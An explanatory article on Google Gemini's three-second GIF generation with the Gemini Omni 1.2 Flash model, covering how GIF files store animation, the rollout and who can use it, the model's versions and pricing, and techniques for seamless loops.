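# GIF generation in Google Gemini with the Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash model

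## What a GIF is and how it stores a three-second animation

On 20 November 2026, Google added GIF generation to Gemini, its AI assistant. A user describes an animation, or uploads photos or a video, and gets back a short loop. *Gemini can now be your go-to source for making GIFs* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the loops last about three seconds and are made by Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, a model that generates video.

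GIF (Graphics Interchange Format) is an image file format from 1987. A single GIF file can hold several still pictures, called frames, which a program can show in order and then repeat from the first. The frame rate is the number of frames shown per second (fps). A clip that restarts when it ends is a loop, and a loop is seamless if a viewer cannot see the restart.

In everyday speech, people call any short silent loop a GIF, whatever its file format, and much of what websites and messaging apps show as GIFs is really video. In October 2014, the image host Imgur began converting uploaded GIFs to H.264, a compressed video format, and gave the links a .gifv ending so that they still looked like image links. The messaging app Telegram began re-encoding all GIFs as MPEG-4 video in January 2016, and said this saved up to 95% of the disk space for the same picture quality. Modern video formats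 save space by storing much of each frame as changes from neighbouring frames, which GIF can do only crudely. They can also show millions of colours, which GIF in practice cannot.

McNeal reported that users can download Gemini's loops in the .gif format, which makes them GIFs in both senses. The downloaded files therefore have the limits of that format, which dates from the modem era.

### Inside the file

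CompuServe, an American online service, released GIF on 15 June 1987. The company needed colour pictures for its download areas, which its earlier black-and-white format could not provide, and the files had to be small enough for slow telephone connections. CompuServe's *Graphics Interchange Format* (1987) defines a way to store and transmit raster graphics, which are images made from a grid of pixels. That first version, 87a, could hold several images in one file but could not set how long each stayed on screen. Version 89a, released in July 1989, added this timing, along with transparent pixels and room for comments and program-specific data.

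CompuServe's revised specification, *Graphics Interchange Format Version 89a* (1990), says in an appendix that GIF is "not intended as a platform for animation", though it adds that limited animation is possible. Most of the awkwardness described below arises because GIF was not designed for animation.

A GIF file starts with six characters, "GIF87a" or "GIF89a", and then gives the width and height of the canvas. A table of colours usually comes next. The frames follow, each with a small control block, a descriptor that gives the frame's size and position on the canvas, and the compressed pixels. A final byte marks the end of the file.

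A pixel in a GIF does not contain a colour. It contains a number that points to an entry in the colour table, or palette, and the entry gives the actual colour as amounts of red, green and blue, one byte for each. The largest table has 256 entries and takes up 768 bytes. One table can serve the whole file, or a frame can bring its own, so a frame has at most 256 colours even though the animation as a whole may have more. Those 256 can come from anywhere in a range of about 16.8 million shades. For a logo or a cartoon that is plenty. For a face or a sunset, the software that writes the GIF has to throw most of the shades away, and the result shows visible bands of colour unless the software dithers, which means scattering pixels of two available colours so that the eye blends them into a third. (There is a trick for full colour: cut one picture into many small tiles, each with its own palette.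 The files become very large, and many programs play the tiles as if they were frames of an animation.)

After the image is reduced to 256 colours, the encoder (the program that writes the file) compresses it with a method called Lempel–Ziv–Welch, or LZW. The compression is lossless, so the decoder (the program that displays the file) recovers exactly the same pixel numbers. The encoder reads the pixels from left to right and top to bottom, building a table of the runs of pixels it has already met. At each point it finds the longest run that is in the table, writes the short code for that run, and adds a new entry for the run plus the pixel that follows. The decoder can rebuild the same table from the codes as it reads them, so the file doesn't need to include the table.

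Suppose the top row of a picture is 480 pixels of the same blue. The first code covers one pixel, the second covers two, the third three, and so on. Thirty codes cover 465 pixels, and a thirty-first covers the last 15. At nine bits per code, the row takes about 35 bytes instead of 480. Codes lengthen as the table fills, up to 12 bits, which is enough for 4,096 codes. The encoder can then clear the table and start again.

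LZW compresses grainy or dithered pixels poorly because long runs of them seldom repeat. The small palette makes dithering attractive for photographic footage, but dithering undoes much of the compression.

The control block in front of each frame sets a delay, in whole hundredths of a second, that the decoder waits after drawing the frame. A GIF has no field for a frame rate, so evenly spaced frames can run only at 100 fps divided by a whole number, such as 50, 33.3, 25 or 20 fps. The same block determines whether the frame then stays on the canvas, is replaced by the background colour, or is replaced by whatever was there before. If it stays, the next frame can be a smaller rectangle that covers only the part of the picture that has changed, or it can use transparent pixels to let the old picture show through. This crude reuse of the old picture, mentioned earlier, is the only way GIF saves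 space between frames.

Neither of CompuServe's versions of the format defines a way to repeat an animation, so by default a decoder shows the frames once and stops at the last. Netscape added repetition in September 1995 with version 2.0 of its web browser, Navigator. It used the application extension, a block that CompuServe had left open for software makers' own data. Netscape's block contains the label "NETSCAPE2.0" and a number of repetitions, with zero meaning "forever". Most browsers now recognise this block, and most people now use "GIF" to mean an endless loop, but the block has never strictly been part of the specification.

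GIFs have no sound, because the format has blocks for pictures, text, comments and application data but none for audio. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) lists more natural speech among the model's improvements, but any speech in a clip is lost when the clip is converted to a GIF.

### Three seconds in numbers

These rules can be applied to a three-second loop, the length that Gemini makes, at 24 fps with frames 480 pixels wide and 270 high. The frame rate and frame size are assumptions, chosen to fit Google's documentation. *Gemini Omni Flash*, a developer page for the earlier version 1.1, gives 24 fps as the output rate, and *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* gives 16:9 landscape, the shape of a 480 by 270 frame, as the default. According to the technology site Android Authority, a GIF generator that Google announced in 2024 also ran at 24 fps, with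 larger frames of 360 by 640 pixels.

Three seconds at 24 fps is 72 frames. Each of them should stay on screen for 100/24, or about 4.17, hundredths of a second, and the format cannot store that number because delays are whole. The encoder has to round, and it has some choice in how:

| Delay per frame, in hundredths of a second | Average frame rate | Length of 72 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 4 throughout | 25 fps | 2.88 seconds |
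| 5 throughout | 20 fps | 3.60 seconds |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, repeated twelve times | 24 fps | 3.00 seconds |

The mixed pattern works because five delays of 4 and one of 5 add up to 25 hundredths of a second, and twelve such groups make 300. The pattern doesn't make the file larger, since every frame already has its own delay field. Few viewers would notice if every delay were 4 instead, which plays the clip about 4% too fast. A delay of 5 throughout is worse because it makes the loop a fifth longer and visibly slows the motion.

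Size is the harder constraint. A frame of 480 by 270 has 129,600 pixels, so at one byte per pixel the 72 frames take about 9.3 MB before compression. In full colour, at three bytes per pixel, they would take 28 MB, so the palette alone saves two thirds. The control blocks and descriptors for all 72 frames add only about 1.3 kB, and a separate full palette for every frame would add another 55 kB.

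How much LZW shrinks the 9.3 MB depends on the picture. One animated GIF of a rotating globe has 44 frames of 400 by 400 pixels, or 7.0 MB at one byte per pixel. The finished file is 1.0 MB, about a seventh of that. At the same ratio, the three-second example would be 1.3 MB. But a globe compresses well because the corners of every frame are empty. If the clip shows a crowd or the camera moves, most of the pixels change between frames, and LZW could save far less. If it only halved the data, the file would be 4.7 MB.

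The starting size grows in proportion to the number of frames and their area. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash can generate 15 seconds of video, according to Google's announcement of the model, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026). A GIF of that length, with the same frame size and rate as the example, would have 360 frames and a starting size of 46.7 MB. Three seconds at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the size of a high-definition screen, would start at 149 MB. Halving the frame rate to 12 fps, a common way to save space, reduces the example's starting size to 4.7 MB but makes the motion choppier. Delays of 8, 8 and 9 in rotation keep the length at exactly three seconds.

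A GIF is practical when it is short and small, and a three-second GIF of modest size is easily small enough to send in a chat. It is less clear whether file size is the reason for Gemini's limit, because three seconds is also the shortest clip that Google lists for version 1.1 of the model. The limit may come as much from the model as from the format.

Through the developer interface, version 1.1 returns its clips as MP4, a common type of video file, as Google shows in a sample response. If the Gemini app works similarly with version 1.2, a later step must convert the video to a GIF by choosing the palette, rounding the frame delays and dropping the sound. Posting the GIF on Telegram then triggers a second conversion, back into video.

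### Image models, video models and frame consistency

The GIF format specifies only how a file stores frames, so the frames can come from drawing, filming, screen recording or either of two kinds of AI model.

An image model generates still pictures, usually from a text description or another picture. Google's is Nano Banana, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page lists as a tool to "create and edit detailed images". An animation from an image model is a series of stills, and the difficulty is getting each picture to follow from the one before. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which gained GIF generation a couple of weeks before Gemini, uses an image model, Images 2.6.

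A video model generates a clip as a whole, including the motion from one frame to the next. Google's video models include the Veo and Gemini Omni families, and the model that makes Gemini's GIFs belongs to the Omni family. According to Google, Omni version 1.1 accepts text, images and up to ten seconds of existing video as input and returns video.

Frame consistency is how well people, objects and background keep their appearance from one frame to the next. It fails if a dog's collar changes from red to orange between frames, or if a window drifts along a wall. A bad frame in a long film appears once, for a twenty-fourth of a second, but in a three-second loop it repeats twenty times a minute. Google promised "consistent quality across every frame" in its announcement of GIFs in Gemini, which McNeal quoted, and Nangia advertised "stronger consistency" for the model in general. Both are the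 vendor's descriptions, and neither comes with a measurement.

Consistency also affects the size of the file. The encoder can leave a background out of later frames if its pixels don't change, but it has to keep storing one that shimmers even slightly. If the conversion gives each frame its own palette, a wall that was steady in the video may change shade slightly from frame to frame in the GIF. A single palette for the whole file prevents this, but then all 72 frames have to share the same 256 colours.

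## GIFs in Gemini: what Google released and who can use it

Google announced the tool on X on 20 November in two posts, one advertising it and one explaining access. The advertisement, which McNeal quotes, told users to "say goodbye to searching for the perfect one" and to "create any GIF you can imagine", from looping photo effects to funny memes. People usually search for GIFs in libraries such as Giphy and Tenor, where they type a word and pick from existing clips. Google restricts what the loops may show, so "any GIF" is not literally true. *Plus besoin de chercher le GIF parfait, Gemini peut maintenant le créer* (Ny Ando A., 2026) reproduces the access post in full.

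### The hidden button of October

Signs of the tool had appeared more than six weeks earlier. The Japanese site Jetstream regularly decompiles new Android apps, turning the finished program back into readable code, to look for features that the maker has not yet switched on. On 5 October, 石井 (2026), in *「Gemini」生成画像のGIFアニメーション化対応へ【アプリ解析】*, decompiled version 17.64.13 of Google's Android app, which Google had released that day. The code contained a small round button with a play icon, labelled "Animate image", next to the download button on pictures that Gemini had generated. The code kept the button invisible, and 石井 found no sign that Google had switched it on for users.

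The label came with a line of text, "animate this image into a GIF", which is named as a prompt in the code. Tapping the button would therefore probably have sent that text to Gemini as if the user had typed it. If so, the button was only a shortcut for a request that users could make in the chat, which is how the released tool works. The posts of 20 November don't mention the button, so it is unclear whether Google ever released it.

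McNeal described Google as "playing a bit of catch-up" with OpenAI, which presented ChatGPT's GIFs on 4 November. OpenAI did release its feature first, but Google already had a GIF button in its app a month before OpenAI's launch, so it was not simply reacting to ChatGPT. The button's code also predates Omni 1.2 Flash by a month, and the lines that 石井 published do not show which model Google meant to use at that point.

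### Making a GIF from start to finish

Users can make a GIF by typing a request in Gemini's main chat. For example, to congratulate a friend on passing a driving test, a user could type "make a GIF of a raccoon leaning out of a car window and throwing confetti". Users can also open the image or video tool, choose GIF in the format picker and type the description there. Ny Ando A. advises users to state what should move, which in this example is the raccoon's arm, the confetti and perhaps the street going past behind the car.

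Users who don't want to write a description can start from one of Google's templates for memes and reaction GIFs. Reaction GIFs are loops that people send in place of a written reply, such as a shrug or a slow clap. The user picks a template and adapts the request, and the model generates the GIF.

A user can also upload references, which are pictures or clips that guide what the model generates. Gemini accepts up to five images and one video for a GIF, according to Ny Ando A. Google's own example of a photo reference is a woman who gave herself laser eyes, as Козачинский (2026), in *Gemini теперь создает GIF-анимации по текстовому запросу*, describes it. With a video, a user might upload a clip of a cat jumping off a shelf and ask Gemini to add a cape that flaps on the way down. (That example is invented, and Google does not allow video uploads in every region.)

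Gemini's model uses a video reference to generate frames, so the cat in the loop may not exactly match the cat in the clip. An ordinary GIF converter copies the clip's frames and changes only their colours, size and timing. A converter is therefore better for someone who wants three particular seconds of a real video with its content unchanged.

Gemini then returns a loop of about three seconds. If the raccoon looks wrong, the user can ask for a change in the same conversation. Ny Ando A. lists replacing a character, removing an object and adjusting part of the scene as examples. For the driving-test GIF, the user might write "make it a badger" or "take the other cars away".

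The user can copy the GIF and paste it into a message, an email or a document, or download it as a .gif file. Ammon News' *Forget searching for GIFs, Gemini can now make its own*, a reprint of a Digital Trends article, notes that pasting works only in apps that support it. Downloading is the safer choice for anyone who wants to keep the GIF or post it elsewhere.

### Which plans and countries

Subscribers to any paid Google AI plan (Plus, Pro or Ultra) can make GIFs in Gemini worldwide. People without a subscription can make them only in the US, Canada, the UK, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Germany and France.

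Google is rolling the tool out gradually, so an eligible user may not see a GIF option in the format picker yet. A missing option doesn't show that Google has excluded the user's country or plan.

News reports contradicted one another on almost all of this. On the day of the announcement, McNeal wrote in Android Authority that the tool was available only in seven countries, not including France, and made no exception for subscribers elsewhere. Two days later, Козачинский listed the same seven countries in the Ukrainian magazine Focus and told readers in other regions to wait. This is weak confirmation because he took his account of the launch from another news site, SammyFans. On 23 November, Busi (2026) wrote in *Dopo ChatGPT, anche Gemini ora permette di creare GIF* that GIFs were not yet available in Italy at all.

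Google probably caused some of the confusion by writing that GIFs were "available to all Google AI subscribers and free of charge in" the eight countries. This could mean that only people in those countries have the tool, or that subscribers everywhere have it and only the free access is limited to those countries. The word "all" favours the second reading, which both Ny Ando A. and the Digital Trends article adopted. On that reading, Busi's statement is true only of Italians who don't pay, unless the gradual rollout had not reached Italian subscribers by then.

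According to Ammon News, Google's help page still listed a Google AI plan as a requirement on 22 November, two days after Google had announced free access. McNeal took the three-second length from Google's help pages but gave no source for his list of countries. Google may have first planned a narrower launch, for subscribers in seven countries, and then widened it without correcting the help page in time. That would explain both the plan requirement and McNeal's list, but it is an unconfirmed guess. The access post is the better guide because Google wrote it for the launch and it lists each country.

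The list of countries with free access had not grown by 23 November, when Ny Ando A. named the same eight. The access post gives no date for adding others.

### Limits on use

Neither post gives a daily or monthly limit on GIFs for free users or subscribers. Some limit is likely, because Google sets one for still images. The April 2026 version of Google's help page *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* mentions a daily quota for images made with Nano Banana 2, the standard image model at the time, but gives no figure.

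According to the same page, users must sign in to generate images. Those under 18, or under the applicable age in their country, cannot use the feature with a personal Google account, and school accounts may have different restrictions. Availability also depends on the languages and countries that each Gemini app supports, which limits what "worldwide" means in practice.

Google wrote these rules seven months before it added GIFs, so they don't settle what a 16-year-old can do with the new tool. They probably apply to GIFs to some extent, since the image tool is one way to make them, and it would be odd for Google to bar a teenager from making still pictures but allow moving ones.

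### A model that had required the Ultra plan

Free access to GIFs is generous, given that Google had mostly limited the underlying model to its Ultra plan. When it released Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November, only Ultra subscribers could make videos with the model in the Gemini app. Oberoi thought it plausible that Plus and Pro subscribers would get access eventually, but could not give a date.

People without a subscription had to use other Google products. In Google Vids, a video editor, they could make three 15-second videos a month. Google also brought the model to Flow, its tool for making AI films, and promised free users there that they could direct scenes and edit them over several turns. Oberoi could not establish whether they would get everything the model can do. Fifteen days later, the picture for consumers was this:

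| Product and output | Start of access | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, videos of up to 15 seconds | 5 November | Ultra subscribers |
| Google Vids, 15-second videos | 5 November | Free users too, with three videos a month |
| Flow, scenes and edits | 5 November | Free users too, possibly without all features |
| Gemini app, GIFs of about three seconds | 20 November | All Google AI subscribers, and free users in eight countries |

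GIFs thus brought the model to Plus and Pro subscribers inside the Gemini app, and to many non-paying users. Oberoi reported that the model generates clips of three to 15 seconds, in one-second steps, so a GIF is about as long as its shortest video.

Cost may explain the difference in access. A three-second clip should need much less computing than a 15-second one, because a video model has to generate every second. The free allowance in Google Vids is 45 seconds of video a month, or the length of 15 GIFs. A free user who made one GIF a day would need about 90 seconds, twice that allowance. If Google does let free users make GIFs daily, it is giving them more seconds of GIFs than of video. Nangia also announced that the model's price through Google's developer service is 30% lower than its predecessor's. But Google has not given cost as a reason for opening GIFs to free users, and without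 a published limit the comparison is rough.

### No hands-on tests

No reviewer appears to have published a hands-on test of Gemini's GIFs. McNeal, Ny Ando A. and Козачинский describe the tool from Google's posts, its documentation or other news reports, and none reports making a GIF with it. The Digital Trends article leaves open whether the results are "actually meme-worthy". Google chose the laser-eyed woman example, so it shows the kind of effect that is possible but not how many attempts an ordinary user would need.

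Anyone with a GIF from Gemini and a free inspection program could find the missing frame rate in a minute, along with the exact length, which is given only as "about three seconds". Judging the loops would take more work, because a tester would have to run the same prompts several times, count how often the restart is visible or an object changes between frames, and check whether an edit to the raccoon also changes the car.

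## How Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash makes a short looping clip

A seamless GIF needs consistent frames and a last frame that leads back into the first. Google has published a fair amount about how its Omni models produce frames, though much of it predates version 1.2. Its announcement of GIFs in Gemini does not explain how the model makes a clip loop.

### From Omni Flash to version 1.2

Google presented the Omni family at its I/O conference on 19 May 2026. Omni Flash reached paying subscribers in the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube Shorts the same day, according to the website Agentpedia. In the Gemini app, it appears to have replaced Veo, Google's previous video model. In June, Google (2026) was still directing developers to Veo 3.1 in its changelog for the Gemini developer service.

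Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* advertised more realistic physics, including gravity and the movement of liquids. It also introduced editing by conversation, in which each request builds on the clip from the previous one. In Google DeepMind's video demonstration, one request moves a violinist to a new setting, the next makes the violin invisible, and a third puts the camera behind the violinist's shoulder.

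The developer preview followed on 30 June. It made clips of three to ten seconds at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels in landscape format). Google Cloud charged $0.10 per second of video and listed several features as still to come, including video references and control over the last frame. WaveSpeedAI's company blog post *what is omni flash* reports that Nicole Brichtova of Google described the ten-second limit as a way to control demand for computing while access widened.

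Version 1.1 came out on 27 August. Nangia and Fortin (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, presented it as adding creative controls for developers. Developers could now extend an existing clip, or supply two pictures and have the model generate the movement between them, which Google calls interpolation. They could also choose a resolution from 360p to 4K, although the model produces the two highest resolutions by enlarging a smaller video. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists a limit of ten images and three videos per prompt. The price at 720p stayed at about $0.10 per second, and TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* reports that 360p cost about $0.03 per second, which made it suitable for drafts.

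Version 1.2 raised the maximum clip length to 15 seconds on 5 November. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), the new maximum applies to generating and editing clips, while extension and interpolation remain limited to ten seconds. Developers can now add two reference images when they edit a video. They can also set a seed, a number that fixes the random starting point, so that repeating a request produces the same clip.

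Version 1.1 could already edit by conversation, but 1.2 does so over the full 15 seconds. A user can swap the background, change the weather or turn a landscape clip into a portrait one without starting again, according to 杨 (2026), who summarized Google's announcement for the Chinese news site DoNews. References can include pictures of a character, product or style, and video clips of up to three seconds. TrustList's software directory entry, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, lists a maximum of six reference images for the Gemini developer service.

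| Version | Release | Clip length | Main additions | List price per second at 720p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni Flash | 19 May (apps), 30 June (developers) | Up to 10 seconds | Video from mixed inputs, editing by conversation | $0.10 |
| Omni 1.1 Flash | 27 August | 3 to 10 seconds | Extension, first and last frame, 360p to 4K | $0.10 |
| Omni 1.2 Flash | 5 November | 3 to 15 seconds | Longer clips and edits, reference images in edits, seed | $0.07 |

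The longer clips make no difference to a three-second GIF, but better consistency would. Oberoi quotes Google's promise of "less visual drift or morphing across motion and camera transitions". Drift is a slow change in how something looks, such as a face that becomes narrower during a shot, and morphing is one shape melting into another. Google also promised to keep a character looking the same across several shots, but a three-second GIF seldom has more than one shot.

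### What Google discloses about the model

The main technical source is Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), a short document on the model's design, data and limits. It covers the first version, and Agentpedia dates an updated card to August, so some details below may have changed by version 1.2.

Omni Flash is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Transformers break their input into small units called tokens and calculate how strongly each token should influence the others. Most chatbots use the same design for text. Omni's tokens can also represent images, sound and video, so one network can combine a written request with a photo of a dog and a clip of someone dancing. The available inputs depend on the service. For example, the card lists audio as an input, but Google Cloud marks it as unsupported in its version of 1.1.

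Google trained the model on video, audio, images and text. The video and audio had written captions at different levels of detail. One clip might have both "a dog runs on a beach" and a full paragraph about the dog, the light and the camera. A model trained on both can respond to short and long requests. Google also filtered the videos for quality, safety and compliance, and removed near-duplicates by comparing their content. The model card does not include the size of the model or the dataset, or the sources of the videos.

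Nor does it explain how the transformer turns a request into moving pictures. That has to come from video models with public designs.

### Generating all the frames together

Most of those models use diffusion, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture or a video. Three seconds of 720p video at 24 frames per second contain 66 million pixels, so the models work on a compressed version made by a trained encoder network. In several open models, the encoder reduces each block of eight by eight pixels, across four frames, to one short list of numbers. This shrinks the clip's 72 frames to 18 grids of 160 by 90 lists.

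To make a clip, the program fills all 18 slices with random numbers. A transformer, guided by the user's request, gradually removes the randomness over perhaps 50 passes. In each pass, it calculates every part of the clip from the other parts, including those in earlier and later slices. A decoder network then expands the slices into 72 full frames.

This helps keep the frames consistent because the beginning and end of the clip take shape at the same time. If the clip shows a dog with a collar, for example, the collar colours in the first and last slices depend on each other. If the early passes make the collar red, they make it red for the whole clip.

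A program that drew each frame only from the previous one would be more prone to accumulating small errors. If every frame came out one brightness level darker than the one before, on a scale of 256 levels, nobody would notice a single step, but frame 72 would be 71 levels darker than frame 1, and a loop would flash each time it restarted. Generating the frames jointly avoids this kind of accumulation, but it doesn't prevent all errors. If the dog runs behind a tree for half a second, its collar can still be a different width when it reappears.

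Google has not confirmed that Omni works this way, but its pricing offers a weak clue. Google bills 5,792 output tokens for each second of 720p video, or about 241 per frame at 24 fps. It bills 1,120 tokens for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel still from its image model Nano Banana 2. The video therefore uses about a quarter as many tokens per pixel, which is consistent with Omni compressing neighbouring frames together. However, billed tokens may not match what the network processes.

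Omni also appears to take an intermediate step between the request and the video. Google's guide to version 1.1 shows a sample response with an entry labelled "thought" before the finished clip. The model may first plan the scene in text, as many chatbots do before answering. It could then generate all the frames at once or in several chunks, each continuing from the last. Even if it works in chunks, a three-second clip might fit into one.

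Whichever method Omni uses, an ordinary clip can be consistent from frame to frame and still jump when it restarts. Frame 40 resembles frames 39 and 41 because the model has trained on real video, where adjacent frames are nearly alike. But frames 1 and 72 are three seconds apart, and in real video a lot can change in that time.

### Known weaknesses and what they mean for GIFs

Google lists three weaknesses in the May model card: keeping everything consistent through edits, generating complex motion and rendering text accurately.

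The first affects anyone who refines a GIF in several steps. If a user asks to replace the raccoon in the car with a badger, the model has to change the animal without altering the car, the street or the confetti. Small unwanted changes can add up to a different scene after five edits. Oberoi reports Google's promise that version 1.2 preserves whatever the user doesn't ask to change, but doesn't confirm it. Users who know exactly what they want may get better results by putting it all in one request, and by starting over if the third or fourth edit goes wrong.

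In complex motion, such as a group dance, a fight or two hands tying a knot, many parts move and partly hide one another. A short GIF gives the model less time to make mistakes, but the loop repeats any that occur, such as a hand that briefly has six fingers. Complex motion is also harder to loop because every moving part has to return to its starting position. One clear action, such as a wave or a nod, avoids both problems.

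The weakness with text is probably the most troublesome, because so many memes depend on a caption. A misspelt word ruins the joke, and wobbling letters are distracting even when the spelling is right. Google DeepMind does present text as a strength of Omni. One of its sample prompts has the model display a sentence word by word, each in a different animated style, and the sentence describes the model as able to do "pretty good" text. This is consistent with the card, where the only limitation given for text is that perfect accuracy remains a challenge.

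A reference image may help with lettering, since Google says version 1.2 can keep the text on a product's packaging stable as the camera moves. Generating the GIF without words and adding the caption in an editing program is more reliable, because the letters are then the same in every frame.

### Evaluations and rankings

In May, Google promised that when it opened Omni Flash to developers, it would publish evaluations of generating video from text, a picture or references, and of video editing and image generation. Developers got access six weeks later. Google DeepMind's page for the model advertises "exceptional results" in all of these areas except image generation, but gives no scores.

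*Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*, an item on a DeepLearning.AI site, reports that the first version of Omni Flash ranked first for video generation and second for editing on Video Arena, an independent ranking. In rankings of this kind, people compare clips from two models and vote for the better one. The Elo system, also used to rate chess players, converts the votes into points. The item does not give the points, so the size of Omni's lead is unknown.

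According to a WaveSpeedAI post, testers told the news site TechTimes that Omni's raw picture quality might be behind that of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's Wan 2.7, even if its editing was stronger. The Arena result deserves more weight because it is based on votes, while WaveSpeedAI's report is third-hand. The two sources also disagree about whether Omni is better at editing or generation.

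Neither result applies directly to Gemini's GIFs, because both concern the first version of the model. TrustList found no independent test of 1.2 when it listed the model. A comparison of ordinary clips also wouldn't show how well a GIF loops, since a voter who watches a clip once from start to finish doesn't see it restart.

### Why a loop is more than a repeated frame

Suppose a wheel with one red spoke turns 5 degrees per frame. The red spoke points straight up in frame 1 and has turned 355 degrees by frame 72. The next frame would look the same as frame 1, so the program can go back to frame 1 instead, and the wheel keeps turning at a steady speed. At 24 fps, the loop lasts three seconds.

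The last frame of this loop has to be one step short of the first. Adding a copy of frame 1 as frame 73 to make the ends match would show two identical frames in a row at every restart, and the wheel would stand still for a twenty-fourth of a second. The stutter is small, but it comes at the same point every time, so viewers soon learn to expect it.

The same thing happens if the clip keeps its 72 frames and the first and last both show the spoke at 0 degrees. The wheel then completes the circle in 71 steps, so it turns 360/71, or about 5.07, degrees per frame, but it doesn't turn at the restart. Deleting the last frame fixes this and leaves a 71-frame loop that lasts 2.96 seconds, with equal steps throughout, including at the restart.

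Version 1.1 introduced the option to set a clip's first and last frames, and version 1.2 keeps it. To make a three-second loop of a turning wheel, a developer can use the same picture for both frames, ask for one full turn, and remove the duplicate frame at the end. TrustList gives a range of three to ten seconds for interpolation in version 1.2.

But a still picture shows where the spoke is and little about how fast it is moving. A wheel that starts from rest and speeds up can also finish one full turn in three seconds. If it accelerates evenly, its angle after *k* steps is 360 × (*k*/72)² degrees, so it turns 0.07 degrees in the first step and 9.93 in the 72nd. When the clip restarts, the spoke is in the right position, but its speed drops from nearly 10 degrees per frame to almost zero. The viewer therefore sees the wheel speed up, stop abruptly and speed up again.

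For something moving along a path, with position *x*(*t*) and a loop of length *T*, a smooth restart needs two conditions:

*x*(*T*) = *x*(0) and *x*′(*T*) = *x*′(0)

The first condition makes the positions match, and the second makes the speed and direction match. Identical first and last frames guarantee only the first condition. For example, a pendulum passes through its lowest point at the same speed whether it is swinging left or right, and the two pictures are identical. A loop that joins one to the other fails the second condition because the pendulum reverses in mid-swing.

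Even matching speeds don't guarantee a good loop. A model could start the wheel gently, speed it up and slow it to a halt just as it returns to the top. The wheel's position and speed would then match at both ends of the clip, but it would pause every three seconds. That pause would look wrong on a moving car, though it would look natural for a character who raises an eyebrow and lowers it again.

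Scenes with several movements are harder still, because each movement has to complete a whole number of cycles in 72 frames. If the raccoon's arm takes 18 frames to wave back and forth, it completes four waves. If it takes 20, it completes 3.6 and is out of position when the clip restarts. The confetti doesn't return to where it started, so new pieces have to enter at the top as fast as old ones leave at the bottom, and the pieces in the last frame have to be one step short of the positions in the first. The street behind the car has the same problem unless the houses repeat.

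### Methods for seamless loops

In 2000, long before AI could generate video, Arno Schödl and colleagues published video textures, a method that turns recorded footage into a video that can play indefinitely. Their program compares frames to find places where a jump from one to another will go unnoticed. It compares short runs of frames instead of single ones because two pictures of a pendulum at its lowest point may be identical even if it is swinging in opposite directions. The frames just before and after show which way it is moving.

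A similar search would work on Omni's output. A 15-second clip at 24 fps has 360 frames, which contain 289 possible starting points for a 72-frame loop. A program could test them all and keep the one with the least visible restart. This works well for waves, flames or grass, where similar moments recur. A clip of a one-time event, such as a man falling off a chair, may contain no good match.

Mobius, a method from 2025, builds the loop while a diffusion model is generating the clip. It needs no extra training and changes only the order in which the model processes the slices. In the example above, the model processes slices 1 to 18 in order in the first pass. Before the second pass, the program moves slice 1 to the end, so the order becomes 2 to 18, then 1. Before the third pass, it moves slice 2 to the end as well.

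From the second pass on, slice 18 is therefore next to slice 1, and the model fits them together as it does any two neighbouring slices. The starting point of the sequence moves with every pass, so no part of the clip stays at the edge, and the slices end up forming a ring. Because the model treats the join as continuous video, it tends to match the motion as well as the positions. Making the first and last frames identical doesn't ensure that the motion matches. Mobius reports livelier motion and better picture quality than earlier methods that animated part of a still photograph.

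Two simpler techniques need only a finished clip. One is to play it forwards and then backwards. For a loop of 72 frames, the program uses frames 1 to 37, followed by frames 36 back to 2. The positions always match, but the direction of motion reverses at both ends. This works for a swaying flower but not for a person pouring tea, because the tea would flow back into the pot.

The other technique is a crossfade, which blends the end of the clip into its beginning. Omni works in whole seconds, so the program could request four seconds, or 96 frames. Frames 73 to 96 then fade into frames 1 to 24, and frames 25 to 72 follow unchanged, so the loop is again 72 frames long. The blend is hard to see in clouds or smoke, but a person may have a faint double image for a second, such as two half-transparent arms.

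Google has not said which of these methods Gemini uses, or whether it uses any. Interpolation is plausible because Omni already offers it. Google DeepMind demonstrates it with a shot that is almost a loop. The camera moves towards a television playing the opening scene, and the prompt specifies a "Seamless video". If the television picture fills the last frame, the clip can restart with hardly any break.

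To make a GIF from a written description, Gemini would first have to create the picture used as both the first and last frame. It could instead add "seamless loop" to the user's request and rely on the model to follow that instruction, but then some GIFs would restart smoothly and others would jump.

Examining the GIFs could narrow down which method Gemini uses. If the first and last frames consistently matched across GIFs, that would suggest interpolation, and double images near the restart would suggest a crossfade. If the second half repeated the first half's frames in reverse order, Gemini would be playing the clip backwards. A method like Mobius would be the hardest to detect because it leaves no special frame.

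### What three seconds cost

Gemini users don't pay for each GIF, but developers who use the same model pay for each second of video. Google's price page lists the first Omni Flash at $17.50 per million video tokens. A second of 720p video takes 5,792 tokens, so it costs $0.101, or about $0.30 for three seconds. Version 1.1 also cost about $0.10 per second.

Google's price page lists version 1.2 at $12 per million video tokens, according to TrustList. The number of tokens per second is unchanged, so a three-second clip uses 17,376 tokens and costs about $0.21. This works out to about $0.07 per second, which matches the figure 杨 gives in the summary of Google's announcement and fits the 30% reduction that Nangia advertised.

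| Resolution in version 1.2 | Price per second | Price of three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 360p | $0.023 | $0.07 |
| 720p | $0.07 | $0.21 |
| 1080p, enlarged | $0.104 | $0.31 |
| 4K, enlarged | $0.209 | $0.63 |

Google has not disclosed the resolution at which Gemini generates GIFs. The cheapest setting, 360p, might be enough, since a landscape frame at that resolution measures 640 by 360 pixels, which is larger than many GIFs. Developers cannot request clips shorter than three seconds, so a clip from this model costs them at least seven cents. Each edit produces a new clip, so making a GIF at 720p and changing it three times would cost about $0.83 at developer prices.

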